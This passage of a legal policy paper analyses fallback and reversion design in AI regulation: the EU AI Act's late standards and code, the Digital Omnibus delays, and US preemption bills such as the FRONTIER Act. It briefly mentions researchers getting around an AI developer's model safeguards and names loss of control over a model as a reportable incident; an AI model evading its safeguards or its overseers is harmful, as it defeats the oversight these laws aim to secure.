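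The code came out in July 2025, more than two months after the first date but before the second. The Commission endorsed it and did not impose common rules. The obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

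This fallback is more precise than Article 41 because it names a date, but it still leaves the decision to the Commission, which had an interest in finding the code adequate. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, had organized the drafting, so a finding of inadequacy would have reflected badly on its work and given the Commission more to do.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can still use the fallback. The Commission must keep monitoring the code, and new models may create risks that the code's drafters did not foresee. The date of August 2, 2025 clearly applies to an unfinished code but may not apply to an inadequate one. If it does not, the Commission could still replace an inadequate code with common rules. However, a developer could argue that the whole clause expired in August 2025.

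The Digital Omnibus did not change this clause, but it removed the Commission's related power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU (original Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Lawmakers decided that codes had too little legal effect to need such approval.

A second code, on labeling AI-generated content, has a similar fallback. The European Commission planned to assess the code after its publication on June 10, 2026, and can adopt common rules if it finds the code inadequate. The fallback clause does not mention late codes.

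### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

The Commission also missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for issuing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that it released a draft for public comment on May 19, more than three months late. The Act has fallbacks for late standards and a late code but none for late guidelines. When the draft came out, the first high-risk rules were due to apply in less than three months, and most companies had neither standards nor final guidelines to follow.

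By then the Commission had proposed to move that date. Under its proposal of November 19, 2025, the high-risk rules would start only after the Commission confirmed that companies had enough support, such as standards and guidelines. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the rules would start six months after that decision for Annex III and 12 months after it for Annex I. If the Commission never made the decision, the rules would start on a final backstop date.

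Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the backstops. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets fixed dates.

| High-risk systems | Original start | November 2025 proposal | Adopted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
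| Regulated products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's decision, August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |

The new law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on August 2.

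The proposal could have brought the rules into force before the fixed dates, but probably not by much. If the last standards had arrived in April 2027 and the Commission had confirmed them immediately, the Annex III rules would have started in October 2027, about two months before their fixed date.

The fixed dates also give companies less reason to delay the standards. Under the proposal, a company with experts on a drafting committee could have postponed its own obligations by slowing the work, at least until the backstop. Under the adopted text, late standards do not postpone those obligations unless lawmakers change the date again.

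### Why postponement is not reversion

When a delegation reverts, another regulator or rule takes over and the body that failed loses some control. The Omnibus instead delayed the high-risk requirements, leaving CEN and CENELEC with their task and the Commission with a fallback power it had not used. Member states did not regain the power to fill the gap, because the Act remained in force and still covered the subject. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, continue to apply to AI in the meantime.

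Some effects of the delay are permanent. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the original date, a hiring tool that first went on sale in early 2027 would have had to meet the requirements. Now its developer can keep selling the same design after December 2027 without ever meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

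Lawmakers justified the postponement by saying that, without standards or working national authorities, costs would be much higher and countries might apply the rules differently. That is a fair argument for a delay, but the Act already had a remedy for missing standards, which the Commission had not tried.

### Did the fallbacks hurry the drafters?

The code of practice is the better evidence that a fallback can work. Developers had a say in drafting the voluntary code, and the alternative was binding rules written by the Commission. They also knew when the Commission could step in, and the code was ready a few weeks before that date. In the earlier inequality, *L* was substantial for the developers and *p* was at least believable.

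However, the developers' obligations also began on August 2, 2025, so the developers would have wanted a finished code by then even if the Commission could not have replaced it. The Commission was also organizing the work and had strong reason to push for a result. It is impossible to tell from a single code which of these pressures mattered most.

The standards fit a different explanation, in which the legislature moved the deadline when the fallback was due. The standards bodies sped up their work in October 2025, but the threat of common specifications was probably not the reason, because the press reported that same week that the Commission was not considering them. The approaching start of the high-risk rules is a more likely cause.

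That start date worked somewhat like the American ban on burying hazardous waste. If the standards were late, companies would still have to meet the requirements, but without an official method for showing that they had. Companies therefore had a strong reason to want the standards finished, but also a reason to ask for more time. Some governments also asked for a delay, and lawmakers granted it, much as the US government repeatedly postponed the REAL ID rules for air travelers.

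If the standards are still missing in late 2027, the Commission can again choose between writing specifications and asking lawmakers to postpone the new dates. Companies have some reason to expect another delay, since the first date was postponed six days before it arrived.

The Omnibus also sets several new deadlines for the Commission, two of them for delegated acts. Missing one of these two would have nearly the opposite effect of missing the other. One requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by August 2, 2027 that limit the Act's requirements for products where another EU law gives equal protection. If the Commission is late, the full requirements will still apply, so manufacturers have a reason to press it to finish.

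The Omnibus removed most of the Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery and required the Commission to add equivalent ones to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. If the Commission is late, machinery makers will not have to meet them, so they will have little reason to complain. But in both cases the law requires the Commission to act by a set date, so a member state could sue if it misses the date, as Sweden did over hormone-disrupting chemicals.

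### Supervision by the AI Office

The Omnibus also moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise several areas, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as systems that banks or the police provide.

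This transfer did not depend on any national authority having failed, so it was not a reversion. Countries with capable regulators lost the same responsibilities as countries without them, just as American states with good insurance regulators lost part of their antitrust exemption in 2021. The aim was more consistent supervision of companies that make both models and the products based on them.

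A national authority that suspects one of these companies of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to investigate. The office must answer within four months and give reasons if it declines. But the case does not return to the authority if the office declines or misses the deadline. The FCC's power over telephone disputes was more useful because a company could take its case to the FCC when a state commission would not act.

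The Omnibus lets the Commission take back one small grant of authority. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale. For those the AI Office supervises, the Commission must delegate the assessment to approved testing bodies. If a body does not do the work adequately, the Commission "may withdraw the delegation with immediate effect". Reversion is discretionary, but the Commission does not have to hold a hearing or wait for a deadline first. The Commission could presumably give the work to another testing body, which would make this threat easier to carry out than the EPA's threat to take over a state's water permits.

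Member states had to name supervisory authorities by August 2, 2025. The Omnibus cites delays in setting them up as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, but it does not let the AI Office take over where a country has not named an authority. The office's responsibility depends on the kind of AI system and the company that provides it. If a small company sells a chatbot based on another firm's model, a national authority supervises it. In a country without such an authority, nobody there can enforce the transparency rules that already apply.

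The Commission can take such a country to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to fulfil its duty. That may eventually lead the country to designate an authority, but it does not provide a supervisor in the meantime. The country would also have trouble asking the AI Office to look into a large developer, because such requests must come from a national authority through an official contact point, which the country must also designate.

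## American proposals for AI preemption that expires or yields

American states have already passed laws on advanced AI, so Congress has to decide whether to take away their power to regulate it and, if so, when to give it back. Since 2025 its members have proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a three-year ban on some of them, and a narrower ban with no end date. None of these plans would return power to the states if a federal regulator failed to act. The FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 House bill that contains the ban with no end date, would block certain state laws even if the Commerce Department never wrote the rules meant to replace them. Two proposals from November 2026 would avoid this problem by letting stronger state laws stand.

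### From a moratorium to an executive order

The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Senators turned it into a condition on federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain. Shortly before the vote, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws, including ones that protect children. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and the Senate removed the provision almost unanimously.

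By March 2026, supporters of preemption had twice failed to attach it to unrelated legislation and were hoping to add it to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026).

Between those attempts, President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In November 2025 he called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* describes a draft order, leaked the same month, under which the Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department would help pick the targets. Trump signed an order along these lines on December 11. It also told White House officials to recommend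 a federal law that would preempt state laws in conflict with the administration's AI policy, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

An executive order can start lawsuits and put conditions on some grants, but it cannot repeal a state law. EPIC, a privacy group, has made this argument against every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, considers preemption worth pursuing but concludes that it will take a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

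In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. It also advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules, preferring to rely on existing agencies. No existing agency has a general mandate to regulate the most capable models, so a law that followed both recommendations could have taken power from the states without giving any federal regulator a clear duty to use it.

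### A three-year window

Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, had proposed a narrower and shorter preemption than the moratorium. States would lose the power to enforce certain kinds of AI law for three years, while lawmakers could learn what a permanent law should contain. In return, federal law would give the public some protection by requiring the largest developers to disclose how they manage serious risks.

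The first major House draft also used a three-year term. Roll Call reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft with four colleagues on June 4, 2026. The first title of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) deals with frontier AI. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the title's main requirements, including public disclosures, reports of critical safety incidents, whistleblower protections and a system of independent verification organizations.

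The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said this would block a California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could also preempt the three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois.

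The draft's federal transparency and audit duties would reportedly have expired after three years too. If the draft had become law on January 1, 2027, and both terms had started that day, both would have ended at the start of 2030.

| | Through the end of 2029 | January 1, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal transparency and audit duties | In force once their start dates arrive | Expired |
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Probably unenforceable | Enforceable again, unless repealed |
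| Other states | Cannot regulate model development | Can regulate, but have no such law ready |

The three state laws could take effect again without a new vote because preemption makes them unenforceable but does not repeal them. Every large American developer does business in California, so California's law would still require the main companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But it does not require outside audits, so it would not replace the federal audits. The states would also be restarting enforcement after three years with no reason to hire staff for it. When the EPA missed its chemicals deadline in 2026, most states were similarly unprepared to use the power they had regained.

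Letting the federal duties and the preemption expire together is still better than letting only the duties expire, which would leave developers with no rules at either level. If only the preemption expired, developers would have to follow both federal and state rules, and they would have the strongest reason to ask Congress for a permanent settlement.

This arrangement is a sunset, so the states would regain their power on a set date, regardless of how well the Commerce Department had done its work or whether it had done any.

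Congress can also extend a temporary ban. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. A sunset gives the states an advantage, since they regain power if Congress cannot agree on an extension. But companies that have had three years without state rules will lobby hard for an extension.

### The FRONTIER Act's missing condition

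Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill went to committee on July 23. It would preempt fewer state laws than the June draft, but the preemption would be permanent. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations".

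The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The strictest duties apply to "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules.

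That official would have 180 days to finish three sets of them:

- minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks;
- rules for licensing independent verification organizations, private bodies that would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to require new disclosures.

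The preemption in Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

Section 9 has no separate start date, so it would apply from the day the bill became law. It also has no end date and does not depend on the three rulemakings, so the states would still be barred if the Under Secretary missed all three deadlines. In that case, some of the federal duties on developers would still apply, but others would not take effect until the Under Secretary acted.

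| Federal provision | When it starts | If the Under Secretary does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on each new frontier model | At once | Still applies |
| Published framework (large developers) | After one year | Still applies, without federal minimum requirements |
| Yearly audit of compliance with the framework (large developers) | After one year | Still applies |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Once a federal reporting system exists | Probably does not start |
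| Independent verification (very large developers) | One year after the first license | Never starts |
| Lawsuits by state attorneys general over these duties | Once they opt in under federal rules | Probably not possible |

The framework duty works like a mild statutory default. A large developer would have to publish a framework and follow it, and an outside auditor would check whether it had. But without the federal minimum requirements, the developer would choose its own risk thresholds, and the auditor would only check whether it had kept its own promises. Most developers would be comfortable with that default, so few would press the Under Secretary to finish the rules.

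Incident reporting could lapse almost completely. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, through a mechanism that the Under Secretary must set up within 180 days. If the Under Secretary does not set one up, a developer could argue that it has no duty to report yet because it has nowhere to report. The one exception is an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which the developer must report to law enforcement within 24 hours. Section 9 would still stop states from requiring incident reports of their own.

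Independent verification could be delayed without anyone missing a deadline. The Under Secretary must write the licensing rules within 180 days, but the bill sets no date for granting the first license, and the requirement applies to very large developers a year after that license is granted. If the rules came out on time and the first license followed six months later, the requirement would begin about two years after the bill became law. Federal rulemakings with a deadline have taken roughly 410 days on average, judging by Gersen and O'Connell's figures. At that pace, with the same six months before the first license, the requirement would begin more than two and a half years after the bill became law.

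State attorneys general could sue developers for breaking some of the federal rules, but only after opting in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, enforcement would probably fall to the US Attorney General alone. A state could then lose the power to enforce its own frontier law without gaining the power to enforce the federal rules.

Even if the Under Secretary met every deadline, the new act would leave a gap at the start. California's frontier law, SB 53, already requires large developers to publish frameworks, but it would become unenforceable during the act's first year, before the federal duty began. Companies would probably leave their frameworks online, since many published them before any law required it, but they would be free to weaken them.

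States such as California have one argument for keeping their laws, which is that Section 9 refers to "new" obligations and a law already in force imposes nothing new. However, the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A court could reasonably choose either reading.

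The preemption also covers more companies than the federal duties do. Under Section 9, states cannot apply rules on catastrophic risk to anyone who builds an AI model, including developers far below the federal thresholds. A small company that trained a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations would have no duties under the act, and no state could require it to disclose the risk.

The Under Secretary could only widen this gap, because the bill allows the official to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not to lower them. The bill directs the official to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Such improvements would usually be a reason to lower the computing threshold. Raising the thresholds would release some companies from their federal duties without restoring the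 states' power to regulate them.

An Under Secretary who did nothing would face few consequences. Someone could sue over the missed deadlines, but the bill contains no special right to do so, and courts often give agencies more time. In a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised the revised bill for having "clocks tightened", but the Under Secretary would lose no authority by missing the shorter deadlines.

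The bill does contain one accidental hammer. After a year, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement in the form the Under Secretary prescribes. Read literally, this provision would require every large developer to stop that work if the Under Secretary prescribed no form. It's hard to imagine anyone enforcing that, and the penalty is only $10,000 a day, but company lawyers would still want the form to exist. The drafters could have put similar pressure behind the more important rules.

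### What the executive can do without a statute

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models without a new law from Congress. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for security assessments of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Later that month, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Lawfare reported in October that the demand, made on June 12, forced Anthropic to withdraw the models until July 1, and described the result as a licensing system in practice.

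So if Congress preempted state laws and the federal regulator then wrote no rules, the federal government could still act against a particular company within days. But an order to one company sets no rules for the others, and officials who want to avoid a dispute with the industry can decline to issue one. State law is most useful as a fallback when federal officials don't want to act, and export controls don't help then. The power to issue such orders may even weaken the case for finishing the rules, because an administration can deal with the most alarming models without them.

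The FRONTIER Act would create a formal process for this kind of intervention. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period.

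Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on this ground. Developers could sue to block any other attempt. The limit applies only to actions based at least substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, which leaves a large loophole. A future administration could give a different reason for an export order, such as keeping a model away from a foreign rival.

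The Secretary can act under section 8 without waiting for the Under Secretary's rules, which is the section's one real strength as a fallback. But it says only that the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, not that the Secretary must, and an administration that had let the rulemaking deadlines pass might be no more eager to issue one.

### Should preemption come first?

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, considers the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), he nevertheless concludes that the draft's sweeping preemption would do more harm than the framework would do good. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower, so this conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

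Bullock has also argued that preempting the states first would weaken Congress's incentive to pass real regulation. The reasoning is easiest to see from the industry's side. Developers want a single national standard and would rather not have strict rules. Let *U* be the value of uniformity to them and *C* the cost of a federal safety law. If one bill contains both, they gain from it as long as

*U* > *C*.

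Suppose preemption is worth 10 to AI developers (*U*) and a safety law costs them 6 (*C*), both invented numbers. A bill combining the two is worth 4 to them, so they have a reason to support it. If Congress grants preemption on its own, they get the full 10. A later safety law would then cost them 6 and give them nothing in return, so they will oppose it, and members of Congress who want one will have nothing left to offer.

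A three-year ban partly restores the bargain, because as it nears its end, developers again stand to lose a benefit worth 10 to them and may accept the combined bill, which is worth 4. But they would first try for a plain extension, which would be worth 10. Congress may agree to one, as it did with the internet tax ban.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the crudest version of this problem because it is a combined bill, so Congress would pass the preemption and the safety duties together. But developers would have uniformity on the first day, while the rules that cost them most would still depend on the Under Secretary. The industry would then gain from delay in much the same way as if Congress had preempted first.

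Supporters of preemption have two main replies. The first is that state rules may conflict. A developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so it cannot comply with both states if one requires what the other forbids. Even compatible rules can mean separate forms, deadlines and auditors for each state, and the strictest large state can end up setting national policy.

So far, the frontier laws offer limited evidence of serious conflict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had made little progress, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This makes conflict less urgent but also weakens Bullock's argument. If state laws mostly require what companies already do, *U* is small, and developers have little reason to accept a costly federal law in exchange for removing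 them. The threat of a stricter law in some large state probably matters more than the laws already in force.

The second reply is that states lack the capacity to oversee frontier models. Few have staff who can evaluate one, and the federal government holds much of the relevant intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers and keeps it secret. This is a strong objection to relying on states as the only regulators, but a weaker reason to bar them from regulating before the federal government has built something better. It is especially weak for tasks that a small state office can handle, such as receiving incident reports or making a company publish its safety plan.

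### Federal minimums

On November 19, 2026, three House members released an outline of a bill that would leave the states' power to regulate AI in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the planned SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for states to set their own safeguards. The members were still drafting the legislation and asking for comments.

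Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would reportedly let states keep stronger laws, which would be a major change from the bill Trahan had introduced with Obernolte four months earlier.

Critics had been asking for this. In July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the bill's preemption and its lack of any channel for whistleblowers in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. In September, ARI joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and many others in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). They wanted binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

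A federal minimum needs no trigger to return power to the states, because they never lose it. If the Under Secretary misses every deadline, California's law continues to apply. Nobody has to prove that the federal regulator failed or restart an enforcement office that has been closed for years. This makes a minimum the safest design if the main worry is that oversight will lapse.

The disadvantage of a federal minimum is that it gives developers little in return. They would have to follow the federal rules as well as any stronger state rules, so the industry would gain hardly any uniformity and might fight the whole bill. Disputes can also arise over which laws are stronger. A state rule that requires fewer but much faster reports is not clearly stronger or weaker than a federal minimum, and a court would have to decide whether a company must obey both.

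Some members of Congress have tried to combine the two approaches. Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would preempt certain state AI laws but expressly allow states to protect people more than the federal law does, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The firm noted that the draft's exceptions might leave a lot of room for general state laws, even though its stated goal was a single national rulebook.

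The Senate's main negotiators were considering broader preemption. In September 2026 John Thune, the Republican leader, was working with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Companies could challenge a blocking decision in federal court, Stan reported, but the senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) wrote that negotiators disagreed over how far the legislation should go. The bill's text had not been published, so it was impossible to know whether the override would depend on the federal government carrying out its role under the bill.

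Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and were preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Unless H.R. 9925 passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump can still veto a bill that leaves state laws in place, and Democrats lack the votes to override a veto on their own. A federal law may therefore still have to include some form of preemption.

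### California's offer to accept federal reports

California's own law allows a form of conditional deference to federal rules. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an accepted alternative if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, even if it doesn't require developers to report to California.

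A developer that wants to use the federal route notifies the office. It then counts as complying with the state's reporting rule as long as it meets the federal standard. If the federal standard stops being equivalent, the office "shall" revoke the designation, and the developer has to report to California again.

In the terms used for the other examples, California is the grantor and its own reporting rule is the fallback. The trigger is the end of equivalence, which might happen if a federal agency repealed a regulation or weakened a guidance document. The Office of Emergency Services decides whether equivalence has ended. It can choose whether to accept a federal standard, but it must withdraw acceptance once the conditions no longer hold. Because California's rule remains law throughout, it can apply again immediately.

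Under the clause, a developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal standard also violates California law, so the state's attorney general can seek a penalty even if federal officials do nothing. The 1945 insurance statute gives the public no comparable protection.

The clause could still fail. It requires the federal standard to be equivalent only on paper, so California would go on accepting reports to a federal office that never read them. California's own office could also be slow to notice a change in Washington, or reluctant to declare one. And the clause covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its safety framework under California's rules, however good the federal ones were.

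The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, so the Act's reporting rule could probably qualify if the federal system were operating. California could then accept federal reports and keep the power to require its own. As introduced, however, section 9 would bar the state from enforcing its incident-reporting rule, so the office could not return to that rule if the federal system failed.

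## Designing a reverting grant for AI oversight

Congress could let a federal law on frontier developers displace state laws only while federal safety rules are in force. If the federal agency never wrote those rules, state laws would still apply and oversight would continue. The design works less well if the agency issues an empty rule on time, so the law also needs a test of whether the agency has done any oversight. Staffing is a problem at both levels. The federal center that tests advanced models gets about $10 million a year, and the state offices that would fill in for a federal regulator probably have even less technical expertise.

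### Three versions of one law

Suppose Congress enacts a law on January 1, 2027 and gives a federal agency 180 days, until June 30, to write safety rules for frontier developers. The agency never writes them, and developers have no federal duties without them. (The FRONTIER Act is milder, since some of its duties would start even if the Under Secretary wrote nothing.) Three versions of this law differ only in when they preempt state rules on the same subjects:

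- immediate preemption starts on January 1, 2027, whatever the agency does;
- lapsing preemption starts on the same day but ends if the rules are late;
- delayed preemption applies only while final federal rules are in force.

In every version, preemption ends by January 1, 2030. The 180-day deadline comes from the FRONTIER Act and the three-year limit from the June 2026 House draft. Hung's plan for sharing authority over AI between federal and state governments includes conditional preemption, but the lapsing and delayed versions are illustrations that do not come from a bill.

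Immediate preemption leaves the country without binding rules on frontier risks for 36 months. With lapsing preemption, the gap closes after about six months, when the states regain their power. Delayed preemption leaves no gap, because California's frontier law, which took effect in January 2026, stays in force. If California repealed its law and no other state had one, states would still have the power to regulate under delayed preemption, but there would be no binding rules.

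The results change if the agency does the bare minimum. Suppose it publishes a final rule on time, on June 30, 2027, but the rule lets every developer manage catastrophic risks however it likes.

| Version | Time without real requirements if the agency writes no rule | If it issues an empty rule on time |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate preemption | 36 months | 36 months |
| Lapsing preemption | About 6 months | 36 months |
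| Delayed preemption | None | 30 months |

Against an empty rule, lapsing preemption does no better than immediate preemption, and delayed preemption saves only the six months before the rule appears.

An agency might well choose the empty rule. The Trump administration has tried since 2025 to get rid of state AI laws, so it would probably see their return as a real loss. That makes the threat of reversion stronger than the one Tennessee faced over regulation of its coal mines, which the legislature was content to hand over. But the agency could avoid the loss with almost no effort by issuing an empty rule. Developers would welcome it too, since they would get a single national standard that required nothing of them.

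### Testing whether the agency has used its power

Congress could try to prevent an empty rule by listing what the rule must contain. The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Under Secretary's rules to "address" subjects including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and incident response, but one sentence on each might meet that requirement. California's law also has a list, and Bullock points out that xAI complies with the law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory and general terms.

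A better test would check what the agency has done with its rule. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to send the Under Secretary a report on each very large developer at least every six months. Congress could add a second date, such as June 30, 2028, and end preemption then unless the agency had received at least one such report on every very large developer. With this test, an empty rule would leave a gap of 18 months under lapsing preemption, down from 36, and 12 months under delayed preemption, down from 30.

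The test would need an exception for a developer that refuses to hire a verifier, because otherwise one company's refusal could end preemption for every developer. The agency could still pass if the government had taken that company to court. Counting penalties would be a poor substitute, because a low number might mean that companies were obeying the rules.

The agency could still license lenient verifiers. Bullock warns that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees may compete to cause the least trouble, and considers the Illinois frontier law too vague to prevent this. That law requires only that auditors follow generally accepted standards and have "demonstrated competence". The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words for its yearly compliance audit of large developers, so that audit could have the same weakness. The test should therefore count only reports from licensed verifiers,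 whom the Under Secretary must find independent of the industry.

Congress could also apply the condition to one subject at a time. Bullock would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which states lose their laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting in exchange for strong federal rules on the same three subjects. A reverting grant could match the timing too, displacing each state law only when its federal replacement takes effect. California would stop requiring incident reports once a federal office was receiving them, but would keep its rule on safety frameworks until the federal minimum requirements were in force. The 1945 insurance statute already divides power this way, since federal law returns only "to the extent" that a state does not regulate. An agency that finished the easy rule first would gain control of that subject only.

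### Who may declare a failure

Members of Congress might want to judge for themselves whether the agency has failed, but the Constitution makes that difficult. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a provision that let either chamber of Congress cancel an immigration judge's suspension of a deportation. The House had used it in 1975 against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. The Court held that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, which Congress can do only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president.

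A frontier AI law therefore could not let the House or Senate alone end preemption by resolving that the agency had failed. A joint resolution signed by the president would be lawful, but that would amount to passing a new law. The president could veto it to protect the administration's own agency, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. By contrast, the European Parliament can usually revoke the Commission's delegated power by its own vote.

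Congress could not give this decision to its audit office, GAO, either. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the head of GAO could not decide on binding budget cuts, because Congress can remove that official and may not control how the government carries out a law. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report each year on how many verifiers hold licenses and whether they can meet demand. Its reports could provide evidence of a failure, but GAO could not use them to end preemption.

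Citizens could sue the agency, as they do over late air pollution plans, but *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits what they can demand. Environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The statute required the bureau to keep the land suitable for that protection. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a court can compel an agency to act only if the law requires a specific, separate step, and that a general duty to manage land well does not qualify.

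The justices' example of a duty that courts can enforce came from the 1996 telecommunications law, which required the FCC to write rules on connecting telephone networks within six months. A court could have ordered the agency to issue the rules, but not what to put in them. The three sets of rules due within 180 days under the FRONTIER Act look similar. Someone with standing to sue could ask a court to order the Under Secretary to finish them, but could not get an order to supervise developers vigorously.

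With an automatic date, Congress and the president approve the consequence of a missed deadline when they enact the law, so it takes effect without another vote or a lawsuit to make the agency act. If the rules are missing on July 1, 2027, California can enforce its own law. A developer can argue in court that federal law still preempts the state's, and the judge will check whether a final rule is in force. A statutory default works the same way, because the fallback duties are already in the act and bind companies without any action by the agency.

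The same approach gets around part of *Norton*. A court may be unable to order an agency to review developers' precautions, but when it has to choose between state and federal law, it can decide whether the required reports exist. Judges in insurance cases similarly decided whether a state had "regulated".

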